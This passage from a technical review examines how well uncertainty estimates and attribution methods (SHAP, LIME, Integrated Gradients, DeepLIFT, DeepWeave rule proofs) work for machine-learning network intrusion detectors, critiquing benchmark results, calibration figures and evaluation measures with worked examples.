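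A method with a high AUROC can be of little use at cut-offs that keep the number of alerts manageable. If every unknown flow outranks exactly 92% of known flows, the AUROC is 0.92. But the other 8% of known flows rank above every unknown flow, so on a network with a million flows a day, analysts would have to check about 80,000 known flows before reaching the first new attack. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unknown flows are. Talpini and colleagues consider this an advantage for comparing methods, but their rarity affects the analysts' workload.

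To test whether uncertainty estimates identify errors on known classes, researchers often remove the most uncertain flows and recalculate accuracy on the rest. If the estimates work, accuracy should rise steadily as they remove more flows. However, the result doesn't show which flows were removed. On the million-flow network, all 100 attacks could be among them, and accuracy on the remaining flows would still look excellent. The result also omits the work of reviewing the removed flows. Sending 1% of flows to analysts would give them 10,000 a day to review, which would take 833 hours at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour.

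### Errors on familiar attacks

Talpini and colleagues compared seven detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, which has about 17 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. They withheld the rarest attack classes for a separate test and trained each detector 16 times from different random starting points. On the known classes of NF-ToN-IoT-v2, an ordinary neural network labelled 91.8% of flows correctly, a Bayesian neural network of nearly the same design 96.6%, and a random forest 98.3%. On CIC-IDS2017 the figures were, in the same order, 96.4%, 99.0% and 99.0%.

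They then rejected flows in order of uncertainty, most uncertain first. The ordinary network's accuracy rose at first but dropped once only its most confident predictions remained, which means that errors were concentrated among the predictions an analyst would have trusted most. The accuracy of the Bayesian networks and the random forest rose throughout, which is good evidence that their uncertainty helps identify errors on known classes. This evidence comes from the shape of the curves, because a more accurate detector starts higher even if its uncertainty is uninformative.

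The calibration results in the same paper can't be right as defined. On CIC-IDS2017, ECE exceeds MCE for every detector that has both, for example 0.877 against 0.869 for the ordinary network. ECE is a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and MCE is the largest gap, so ECE can't be larger. With 96.4% accuracy, an ECE of 0.877 would also require the network to have close to the lowest possible confidence in almost every flow it labels correctly. In a 2023 preprint, Talpini and colleagues called all the detectors well calibrated because both errors were below 1, a condition that any classifier meets. They dropped that claim from the published version but kept the numbers, so the paper supports no conclusion about calibration.

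Other work reports more plausible values, though they vary widely between tests. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.68% for a convolutional network in one test and 7.67% in another. A recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence, had 1.98% and 4.52% in the same tests. The convolutional network was better calibrated in the first test but worse in the second, so a ranking from a single test may not hold elsewhere.

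A model with a low ECE can still miss many attacks. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026), the best single model on a sample of 100,000 flows from CIC-IDS2017 had an accuracy of 99.5% and an ECE of 0.003, but it found only 75.2% of the flows in the rare classes (botnets, password guessing and web attacks). Combining several models by majority vote gave the same accuracy but found only 58.9% of these flows. Ensembles can miss more rare attacks than a single model because the other models can outvote the one that recognises the attack.

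Wong and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether a Bayesian network makes safer mistakes, measured by the share of packets labelled benign that were really attacks. On CIC-IDS2017, this share was 44.6% for an ordinary fully connected network and 3.5% for its Bayesian counterpart. On UNSW-NB15, the ordinary network did better, with 3.9% against 15.8%. They also found that every model's certainty was distributed differently for correct and false alerts. But with so many packets, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to help anyone sort individual alerts.

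*Towards trustworthy cybersecurity operations using Bayesian Deep Learning to improve uncertainty quantification* (Yang, Qiao and Lee, 2024) extends the Bayesian autoencoder for anomaly detection. The extended version lets the amount of noise vary from one input to another and models that variation in the compressed middle layer, so that it covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It was tested on UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. The method is meant to tell security teams which anomaly verdicts to accept, so that they have fewer false positives to process. Its practical benefit depends on how many real attacks a team would discard along with the false alarms. Both datasets contain a far larger share of attacks than live traffic, so results on them can't establish what that tradeoff would be in a working security operations center.

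Talpini and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty identifies the flows most worth labelling. They trained Bayesian networks on 1% of the ToN-IoT data, then repeatedly added the flows with the highest mutual information. The networks matched the performance of full training with about 11% of the data, and did better than when flows were chosen at random or by total uncertainty. The non-Bayesian networks needed about 35%. But a random forest needed only about 10% with randomly selected flows, so an operator might save as much labelling by changing the type of model.

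### Attack families missing from the training data

To test detection of unknown attacks, Talpini and colleagues withheld roughly 30%, 60% and 80% of the classes in three scenarios, always starting with the rarest. They calculated the full AUROC and a version restricted to cut-offs that wrongly flag at most 20% of known flows. The restricted version equals the average share of unknown flows caught across those cut-offs, so a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.10. The table gives averages over the three scenarios.

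| Method | ToN-IoT, full AUROC | ToN-IoT, restricted | CIC-IDS2017, full AUROC | CIC-IDS2017, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Energy score | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian network | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian network with distance correction | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
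| Energy-based Flow Classifier | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The ordinary network does worst on both datasets, and on CIC-IDS2017 its restricted score is barely better than guessing. The distance correction that Talpini and colleagues added to their Bayesian network clearly helps at low false-alarm rates. With ten passes per flow, the Bayesian networks took about 20 microseconds per flow, compared with 2 for the ordinary network, so a million flows would take only about 20 seconds.

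Absolute performance is less encouraging. On a network with a million known flows a day, a 20% false-alarm rate means 200,000 wrongly flagged flows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the corrected Bayesian network would catch at most about 41% of unknown flows, and probably far fewer, because its restricted score in the table is 0.39 and the share it catches can only fall as the cut-off tightens. That rate would still produce 10,000 false flags a day.

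Talpini and colleagues conclude that their network is more robust than the random forest, because its restricted score varied less between scenarios. On ToN-IoT it ranged from 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the random forest. This is a reasonable point in the network's favour, but it is based on three overlapping scenarios per dataset. The two methods have nearly the same average scores, and the random forest is simpler and faster. The score of the Energy-based Flow Classifier, designed for unknown traffic, fell from 0.74 to 0.23 on ToN-IoT when only benign traffic and scanning remained in the training set.

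Wong and colleagues report higher figures. They removed all denial-of-service attacks from the training data and checked whether their statistical test would recognise those packets as out-of-distribution. With a fully connected Bayesian network, one of four Bayesian models in the study, the test flagged 89.1% of the omitted CIC-IDS2017 packets at the 5% significance level and 86.9% at the 0.1% level.

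The test flags packets that differ from the correctly classified ones and packets that match several classes. A stricter significance level requires more evidence to establish any difference, so fewer packets count as different from the correctly classified ones, but more count as matching several classes. The significance level is therefore not a false-alarm rate.

A denial-of-service packet that Wong and colleagues use as an example shows the effect. Its p-values were 0.891 for infiltration, 0.047 and 0.024 for two kinds of password guessing, and 0.035 for benign traffic. At the 5% level it matches only infiltration, so the rule would accept it as familiar, but at the 0.1% level it matches all four classes, so the rule would flag it. Wong and colleagues don't say how many packets from known classes the rule flags, so the 89.1% figure is not enough to tell whether the method recognises new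 attacks or flags most packets.

The result also depends on which attacks the researchers withhold. Hung (2026), in *An Explainable XGBoost-Based Framework for IoT Attack Detection*, removed nine attack families one at a time from CICIoT2023, a dataset recorded on a network of 105 devices. Hung tested ordinary detection scores, mostly from tree-based models, rather than uncertainty estimates. The best model, a random forest, caught 80% of attack flows from the missing families on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, when its cut-off allowed false alarms on about 1% of benign flows.

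Denial of service, distributed denial of service and the Mirai botnet remained easy to detect even when they were missing from the training set. Spoofing, reconnaissance and password guessing were much harder to detect. Flooding attacks resemble one another, so removing one family while leaving similar ones in the training set is an easy test. Wong and colleagues avoided that problem by removing all denial-of-service classes together. But they tested no other families, so their results don't show how well quieter attacks can be detected.

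Hung's results also show why comparisons need a common false-alarm rate. At its default cut-off, the random forest missed 7% of attack flows and XGBoost, another tree-based model, missed 30%. But the random forest also raised false alarms on 5.4% of benign flows, compared with 0.9% for XGBoost. When both had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the random forest missed 20% of attack flows and XGBoost missed 28%, so most of the apparent difference came from the cut-offs.

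### Traffic that changes

There is less evidence on whether detectors stay calibrated as traffic changes, although the change can be large. In *DEA-IDS*, Günay and Yağcı (2026) moved a detector from CICIoT2023 to traffic from internet-connected medical devices. Before adaptation, it raised false alarms on 54.7% of benign flows. This rate fell to 0.04% after they kept only features whose distributions were similar on both networks and retrained the detector with a small number of labelled examples from the new one.

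After adaptation, the detector's overall F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are real, was 0.994. But the detector had become worse at finding reconnaissance, spoofed address messages and malformed messages in MQTT, a protocol that many small devices use. These declines had little effect on the overall score because high-volume floods dominated the average.

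Günay and Yağcı didn't measure calibration, but their first figure implies severe miscalibration if attacks are rare on the new network and the detector raises an alarm whenever the probability of attack exceeds 0.5. More than half of all flows would then have a stated probability above 0.5, though almost none of those flows would be attacks. The ECE on the new network would be at least 0.27, however well calibrated the detector was on the original one.

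Pal, Islam and Liew (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation for Trustworthy Deep IoT Attack Detection*, argue that deep networks are overconfident both on familiar traffic and after the traffic distribution shifts. They propose a framework that adds calibration and uncertainty estimates to existing networks and to a small one of their own. They evaluated calibration, uncertainty and distribution shift on IoT-23, a benchmark of traffic from internet-connected devices, and report better performance than earlier methods. Testing these properties separately is the right approach, but a single benchmark contains only a few of the ways traffic can change.

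Conformal prediction has a different problem. Its prediction sets can contain the true label as often as promised and still be too large to be informative. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) tested it on three datasets with five possible labels. On HIKARI-2021, the true label was almost always among the detector's top two. On RT-IoT2022 and CIC-IDS-2018, it often ranked third or fourth, so the prediction sets had to be large to include it, and a set with four of the five labels gives an analyst almost nothing to act on.

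None of these studies compares ensembles, dropout, evidential networks and conformal prediction on the same traffic. In a general review of the methods, *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a large study in which ensembles consistently outperformed the alternatives when data shifted. It also reports that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. These findings make an ensemble a sensible first choice, but they come from outside intrusion detection. The random forest's strong results on traffic suggest that any comparison should also include models that aren't neural networks.

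### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Errors in the labels limit how precisely anyone can measure calibration. Suppose 0.5% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A detector that classified every flow correctly with a confidence of 1 would then appear to be 99.5% accurate and get an ECE of 0.005. Differences of a few thousandths in ECE between methods may therefore reflect label errors more than differences in calibration. This is a practical concern for CIC-IDS2017, which has known labelling errors. Results on its corrected versions, such as BCCC-CIC-IDS-2017, are not directly comparable with results on the original.

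Label errors also affect tests with unknown attacks. Suppose 10% of the flows labelled as a new attack are really ordinary traffic. A perfect method would rank those flows no higher, on average, than other ordinary traffic, so its AUROC would be about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A method that scored higher would be relying on something other than the attack, such as a quirk of how the flows were recorded.

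Duplicate flows have the opposite effect and make detectors look better. The extra copies that Zaro found make up about 18% of the rows in one corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. If a researcher trains on a random 80% of the rows, each extra copy in the test set has at least an 80% chance of having an identical row in the training set, so at least 15% or so of the test flows would repeat training flows. A network can be confident and correct on these by memorising them, which lowers the ECE and improves the rejection curve.

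Removing exact copies only partly solves the problem, because a flooding tool can produce thousands of flows that differ only slightly in duration or packet timing. A random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, even though they come from one attack. Keeping all flows from the same attack session on one side of the split is a stricter test, and withholding whole families from training is stricter still. Hung confirmed that no flow appeared in both the training and test sets, but the random forest's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for benign and malicious traffic) still fell from 0.97 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.84 on the withheld families.

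Attacks also make up about 64% of the flows in ToN-IoT and 98% in CICIoT2023, far more than is realistic, so good calibration on these datasets doesn't carry over to a live network. Detection and false-alarm rates carry over better, because the first is measured only on attacks and the second only on benign traffic, but they still depend on benign traffic on the live network resembling benign traffic in the laboratory.

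Testing on traffic from a later period than the training data comes closest to real use, because an operator always trains on the past. CIC-IDS2017 is poorly suited to this because it covers only five days and its creators staged different attacks on different days, so splitting it by day changes the attack families along with the date. If performance falls, the cause may be drift in ordinary traffic, an unfamiliar attack or both. Researchers would need months of reliably labelled traffic from one network, with the same kinds of attack recurring throughout, to separate these causes.

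## How are a detector's decisions explained, and how reliable are the explanations?

Attribution methods explain an alert by dividing the detector's score among the features of the flow. Four common ones are SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. All four work on a trained network. They can give different explanations for the same flow because they define a feature's contribution differently.

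### The Shapley calculation

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In a detector, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. A simplified detector with two features, a flow's short duration (A) and its small packets (B), might give a score of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.90 with both.

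How much A contributes depends on when we add it. If A comes first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If A comes after B, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. The Shapley value of A is the average, 0.35. For B, the gains are 0.30 and 0.60, so its value is 0.45. Together they make 0.80, which is exactly the difference between 0.90 and 0.10. For n features, the formula is

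φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score when the detector has only the features in the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With two features, the fraction is always ½, which gives the plain averages above.

On its own, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.30. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Removing short duration would lower the score by 0.50, from 0.90 to 0.40, because all of the shared 0.30 would be lost too. An analyst could misread its Shapley value of 0.35 as the size of that drop.

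Calculating SHAP values exactly requires a score for every combination of features. Zaro's 82 features have about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations, so practical versions of SHAP only estimate the values. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, scores a sample of combinations and fits a regression to the results. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, Tian and Wang (2026) used 100 sampled combinations and 100 rows of background data for each explanation, which takes about 10,000 passes through the network.

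### What "without a feature" means

A trained network needs a value for every input, so Kernel SHAP simulates removing a feature by replacing its value with values from background data, a set of other flows, and averaging the resulting scores. To score a flow without its short duration, for example, it substitutes the durations of these other flows. The explanation therefore depends on which flows are chosen.

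Suppose a detector adds 0.02 to its score for each login attempt per minute, and a flow comes from a machine making 30 attempts per minute. Because the detector is linear, the Shapley value of the login rate is its weight, 0.02, times the difference between the flow's rate and the background average. If the background is benign traffic averaging 2 attempts per minute, the Shapley value is 0.02 × 28 = 0.56. If half the background is instead password guessing at 30 attempts per minute, the average is 16 and the Shapley value is 0.28. If all of it is password guessing at that rate, the Shapley value is 0.

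All three numbers are correct, but each applies to a different question, so an attribution is hard to interpret unless its background is stated. An analyst can use a benign background to learn what sets the flow apart from ordinary traffic, or a background of other attacks to learn why the detector chose this label over another attack.

Mixing values from different flows can also produce rows that no real traffic could generate. If Kernel SHAP keeps a flow's 2 million bytes but takes a count of 10 packets from the background data, the packets would have to average 200,000 bytes, far above the usual limit of about 1,500. The neural network still scores that row, and Kernel SHAP uses the score in the attribution.

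### LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one flow. It makes many altered copies of the flow, obtains the detector's score for each and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then chooses the simple model g, usually a linear one, that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

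where f is the detector, π_x is the set of weights, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

With two features, there are four possible copies, counting the original. If all four have the same weight, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, the same as the Shapley values. If LIME halves a copy's weight for each feature removed, the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.50. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of regression, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME lets the user choose the weights. It also generates its copies at random, so repeated runs can differ.

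Integrated Gradients looks inside the network. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x̄ to the flow x and averages the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x_i dt

Suppose the example detector computes 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.30b + 0.30ab, which reproduces all four scores when a and b are 0 at the baseline and 1 for the flow. The gradient for A is 0.20 + 0.30b, and b rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so the average gradient is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.45 for B. These results match the Shapley values because the formula is simple. In a real network, the two methods usually differ, because Integrated Gradients depends on what the network does between the baseline and the flow.

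DeepLIFT also needs a baseline, called the reference. It compares each unit's activation on the flow with its activation on the reference, then passes the differences back layer by layer. For example, suppose a unit outputs a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. Its output is 0 at the reference, where a and b are both 0, and 1 on the flow, where both are 1. The sum inside the unit rises by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 each to A and B. The ordinary gradient at the reference would be zero for both. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs gradients at many points along the line.

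Both methods give a feature no credit if it equals its baseline value. With a baseline of zero, a port scan that receives no replies gets an attribution of zero for "reply packets", even if the lack of replies is what makes it suspicious.

### Explaining an autoencoder

An autoencoder already has a separate reconstruction error for each feature, but the largest error is not always the most suspicious. Some features are hard to reconstruct even in benign traffic. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, proposed AE-pvalues, which compares each error with the errors of the same feature on benign flows:

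p_i = (number of benign flows with a larger error on feature i) / (number of benign flows)

Suppose a flow's duration has an error of 0.30, and 40% of benign flows have a larger duration error. Its count of SYN packets, which request a new connection, has an error of 0.05, but only one benign flow in 10,000 has a larger error for that count. An explanation based on raw errors would pick duration, while one based on p-values (0.4 and 0.0001) would pick the SYN count. Yong and Brintrup used percentiles similarly to judge the error of the whole input.

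In tests on CIC-IDS2017, Lanvin and colleagues found that the method accurately identified the abnormal features and that its output helped distinguish types of attack. Tian and Wang also tried to distinguish types of attack, in traffic inside cars, and found that grouping attacks by their p-values worked better than grouping them by their original features. Floods of messages and random messages formed recognisable groups, but forged messages and replays of genuine ones remained hard to tell apart.

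A small p-value is weaker evidence when there are many features. With 82 of them, an ordinary benign flow has on average 0.8 features with a p-value below 0.01. The method also measures reconstruction error, which can be high for a feature whose own value is normal. All features pass through the same narrow middle layer, so one strange value can distort the reconstruction of others.

### How to measure the quality of an explanation

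Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real neural network, so researchers measure properties that a good explanation should have. The most important is faithfulness to what the model uses. One test replaces random groups of features with baseline values and records how far the score drops. The faithfulness correlation is the correlation between these drops and the total attribution of each group. In the two-feature example, replacing A lowers the score by 0.50, replacing B lowers it by 0.60, and replacing both lowers it by 0.80. The Shapley attributions for the same groups are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.80, which gives a correlation of 0.99.

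A deletion test removes the top-ranked features and measures how much of the original probability is left. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, measure descriptive accuracy by training and testing the detector without the top features and checking how much accuracy it loses. This tests a new network, which may use other features in place of the missing ones, so a correct explanation of the old network can score poorly.

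Robustness means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Maximum sensitivity, a common measure, searches the neighbourhood of an input x for the largest change:

max D(g(x), g(z)), over all z within distance r of x that get the same label

where g is the explanation and D is a distance between explanations. Low values are better. A simpler measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k most important features that remain in the top k after the input changes.

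Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads attribution across features. The usual formula is the entropy of the features' shares of the total attribution, ignoring signs. It is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and log n if n features have equal shares. Sparsity is the opposite, and researchers often compute it as the share of features whose attribution is below a small threshold. If 11 of 19 features have an attribution near zero, an analyst has eight left to consider. Sparsity depends on the network as well as the explanation method. When Tian and Wang trained a network with a penalty for widely spread attributions, its explanations became sparser and detection stayed accurate.

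Robustness, complexity and sparsity matter only for explanations that are also faithful to the detector. An explanation method that listed packet size as the only important feature of every flow would be perfectly robust and sparse, but useless, because its output would not depend on the detector's decisions.

### The methods compared on intrusion data

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses alerts from a working security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a signature-based system, produced the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled groups of them "important" or "irrelevant". Kalakoti and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on a balanced sample of 20,000 groups. It classified 99.6% of the test alerts correctly.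 They then explained 2,000 of its decisions with each method.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is simpler) | Overlap with analysts' features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.34 |

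DeepLIFT leads on every measure except complexity, where Integrated Gradients has the lowest value. If the complexity formula uses the natural logarithm, DeepLIFT's explanations spread importance about as widely as if ten features mattered equally, and LIME's as if 21 did. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both guarantee that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, but their faithfulness correlations are 0.76 and 0.18, so a correct total does not ensure that the right features get the credit.

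The last column compares each method's top features with five that the SOC's analysts consider important, such as how often a signature triggers each day. DeepLIFT's top features included 3.4 of the five on average. Kalakoti and colleagues present this as evidence of reliability, but the comparison tests the network and the explanation together. If the network used a feature the analysts consider irrelevant, a faithful explanation would differ from their list.

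Relevance mass accuracy, a second measure of agreement with the analysts, is meant to be the share of the total attribution that goes to the five features. A share must lie between 0 and 1, but DeepLIFT's scores average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25.3. The formula divides by the sum of all attributions, and when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, that sum is close to zero and the result can be very large. The averages therefore can't be used to rank the methods.

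The differences between methods, including DeepLIFT's lead, are statistically significant for these alerts. But all 2,000 decisions come from one trained network in one organisation, so DeepLIFT might not lead on another detector.

Arreche and Abdallah tested DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes the output back through the network layer by layer. These are "white-box" methods, which use the network's internal weights. From tests on CIC-IDS2017 and two other datasets, they concluded that white-box methods do well on robustness and on completeness, which they define as the ability to give a valid explanation for any input.

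The completeness result follows partly from how Arreche and Abdallah define the term. They treat white-box methods as inherently complete because these methods have access to the network, but they require black-box methods such as LIME to demonstrate completeness sample by sample. Their robustness test adapts an attack that other researchers designed to fool LIME and SHAP. The attack hides a heavily biased model behind a harmless-looking explanation. Methods that don't score altered copies of the input may resist this attack because it was not designed for them, so the result doesn't show that they are robust in general.

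In *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, Munilla and Khammas (2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations before and after small changes to the input. They made the changes with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that gives an input a different label. For 100 samples from each of three datasets, they measured how many of the top ten features stayed in the top ten.

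| Dataset | SHAP, top-ten overlap | LIME, top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.45 | 0.85 |

LIME's lists are more stable on all three datasets, but this is not clearly a merit here. Maximum sensitivity compares inputs with the same label, whereas DeepFool is designed to change the label. If the detector changes its decision, a faithful explanation may have to change too, which is also why some researchers treat changed explanations as a possible sign of evasion. The results fit this reading, since both methods had high overlap on Edge-IIoT, where Munilla and Khammas report that few labels changed, and low overlap on N-BaIoT, where labels changed easily.

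Their other tests favour SHAP. Its top features were more often among those DeepFool altered than LIME's were. When they added an unrelated feature before training, LIME moved it to the top of its ranking after the attack, while SHAP mostly kept it low. However, ranking an unrelated feature highly is a mistake only if the network doesn't use it, and networks sometimes learn to use noise.

The test with DeepFool's altered features, which Munilla and Khammas also call completeness, is not fully defined. They scale DeepFool's change from 0% to 100% and count a sample as a success when at least one top feature is among the altered ones. Because the same features are altered at every scale above zero, the success rate should jump as soon as the scale rises above zero and then stay level. They report a gradual rise, so they must have ignored changes below some minimum size, which the definition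 doesn't mention.

Whether SHAP or LIME ranks higher depends on the measure. In Kalakoti and colleagues' test, their faithfulness was almost the same (0.40 and 0.42), but SHAP was far more robust. In Munilla and Khammas's overlap test, LIME was more stable. A developer can't choose a method from published rankings alone, but a deletion test on the actual detector takes little effort and measures faithfulness directly.

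### Finding shortcuts

Explanations can reveal that a detector gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, which confidence scores can't. Tian and Wang found several cases of this in neural networks that monitor the Controller Area Network (CAN), the shared line on which a car's electronic controllers exchange messages. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data.

One of Tian and Wang's detectors recognised denial-of-service messages in the CAN-MIRGU dataset with an F1 score of 0.999. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all ranked payload entropy, a measure of how varied the bytes are, over the last few milliseconds as the most important feature. Message counts ranked lower, even though a denial-of-service attack works by flooding the line with messages. When Tian and Wang checked the data, they found that every flooding message carried the same payload, eight bytes set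 to the highest possible value. The detector had largely learned to recognise that payload, which an attacker could change.

The detector had learned to associate low payload entropy with fuzzing, an attack that sends random messages, although random payloads should have high entropy. The fuzzing messages in the dataset had random identifiers but identical payloads, in which most bytes again had the highest value. LIME ranked payload entropy first, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients ranked message timing first. Someone using only one method might have missed the problem, and even with all three, Tian and Wang had to look at the messages to understand it.

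A confidence score would not have revealed the problem. The test messages had the same quirk as the training messages, so the detector's high confidence on them was justified, and a calibration test on the same data would have found nothing wrong. An ensemble trained on the same messages would probably not have revealed the problem either.

Once someone has identified a shortcut, training can discourage it. Tian and Wang used a method called Right for the Right Reasons, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

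loss = classification error + λ‖A ⊙ ∇_x z‖²

Here z is the raw score for denial of service, and ∇_x z is its gradient with respect to the input features. A is a list with a 1 for each feature that the network should not rely on and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies A and the gradient entry by entry. The penalty grows when a feature marked 1 affects the score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

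To test this, they used a second dataset, can-train-and-test. They trained a detector only on flooding messages with all-zero payloads and tested it on flooding messages with other payloads. Its F1 score was 0, but rose to 0.61 after further training with the penalty on payload features.

That is a large improvement, but a detector with an F1 score of 0.61 could still miss up to 56% of the attack messages, or up to 56% of its alerts could be false. Tian and Wang also designed the test around a shortcut they already knew about, so the result shows that a penalty can suppress a known shortcut for one type of attack, but not whether it can suppress shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

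Another of their detectors labelled almost every message benign on two other test sets from the same dataset, which were recorded on unfamiliar vehicles. Its average F1 score was 0, but its accuracy was above 98%.

### Explanations built into the detector

The methods described so far reconstruct the reasons for a decision after the network has made it. *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) builds part of the explanation into the detector. It combines a neural network with explicit rules, and each alert comes with a "proof" that lists the rules and network outputs behind it.

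A program derives the rules from labelled traffic. For each type of attack, it finds features whose values differ from those in benign traffic and turns them into conditions, such as "the SYN rate is above the 99th percentile of benign traffic". It joins a few conditions into a rule and tests the rule on separate data. It classes very precise rules as "sufficient" and less precise ones as "helpers". "Disqualifiers" rule out a type of attack. An operator who moves the detector to another network can recalculate the thresholds from benign traffic there and keep the same rules.

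The operator also chooses how the rules and the network interact. In the "Guarded" version, the detector assigns an attack label only when both the network and at least one sufficient or helper rule support it. In the "Deferred" version, the detector consults the rules only when the network's two highest probabilities are close, so many alerts have no supporting rule.

In one alert for a SYN flood, an attack that opens connections without completing them, the proof lists a very high SYN rate with a probability of 0.94 and repeated incomplete handshakes with a probability of 0.88. An analyst can check both against the recorded traffic. Given only an attribution of 0.35 for "SYN count", the analyst would have to work out whether the count was too high or too low, and what it was being compared with.

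Saad and colleagues compared these proofs with SHAP and Integrated Gradients on CIC-IDS2017. Across five separately trained copies of the detector, DeepWeave selected the same main rule for 96.4% of flows. Integrated Gradients selected the same top feature for 24.3%, and SHAP for 18.8%. In a deletion test, removing all the conditions in a proof (2.4 on average) reduced the probability to 11% of its original value. Removing the top ten features reduced it to 65% with Integrated Gradients and 77% with SHAP.

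These figures favour DeepWeave partly because of how the tests were set up. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were applied to a different model, an ordinary network without rules. If that network relies on dozens of overlapping features, removing ten of them will change its prediction little, so even an explanation that ranks the features correctly will score badly. DeepWeave's deletion test used the Guarded version, which cannot predict an attack without a matching rule, so removing the rule's conditions was bound to lower the predicted probability. The rules also stay fixed when the network is retrained, which makes it much easier to select the same one each time. The results therefore show that the proofs describe DeepWeave well, but not that SHAP describes ordinary networks badly.

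Built-in rules did not reduce accuracy in these tests. With 50 labelled flows per type of attack, the Guarded version had an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the same network without rules. With 5,000 flows per type, the scores were 0.92 and 0.79. The comparison with 50 flows favours DeepWeave, because its rules came from a larger pool of older labelled traffic. DeepWeave took 278 microseconds to classify a flow, about twelve times as long as a fast tree-based model. For a network with a million flows a day, that is less than five minutes of computing.

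Rules can contain shortcuts too. Saad and colleagues removed by hand any rules that depended on identifiers from the recording or on known quirks of the benchmark. They could do this because the rules are readable, whereas Tian and Wang had to infer their detector's shortcuts from attributions and then search the data. But the proof explains only the rules' part in the decision. It includes the network's probability without a reason for it, so an analyst would still need SHAP or a similar method to explain that probability.

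## How can an explanation show what the detector is unsure about?

An ordinary attribution gives each feature a single number, which looks equally precise whether the flow is familiar or unlike anything in the training data. Researchers add information about uncertainty in two ways. The first is to explain the same prediction once for each sampled set of weights and report how much the explanations vary, which shows whether the reasons for the score are stable. The second is to explain the uncertainty itself by dividing the entropy or variance of the output among the features, to show which ones make the score uncertain.

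### Explaining one prediction many times

Suppose a detector labels a flow as password guessing. The detector is an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network, so it has several sets of weights, and an attribution method can explain the raw score for password guessing under each set. With five sets, the login rate gets attributions of 0.40, 0.42, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.39, and packet size gets 0.9, −0.1, 0.8, 0.0 and 0.4.

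The login rate and packet size both average 0.40, so an explanation that shows only averages would rank them equally. But the standard deviation is 0.016 for the login rate and 0.45 for packet size. The login rate counts as evidence of an attack in all five networks. Packet size counts slightly against an attack in one network and has no effect in another, so only the login rate is a stable reason for the alert.

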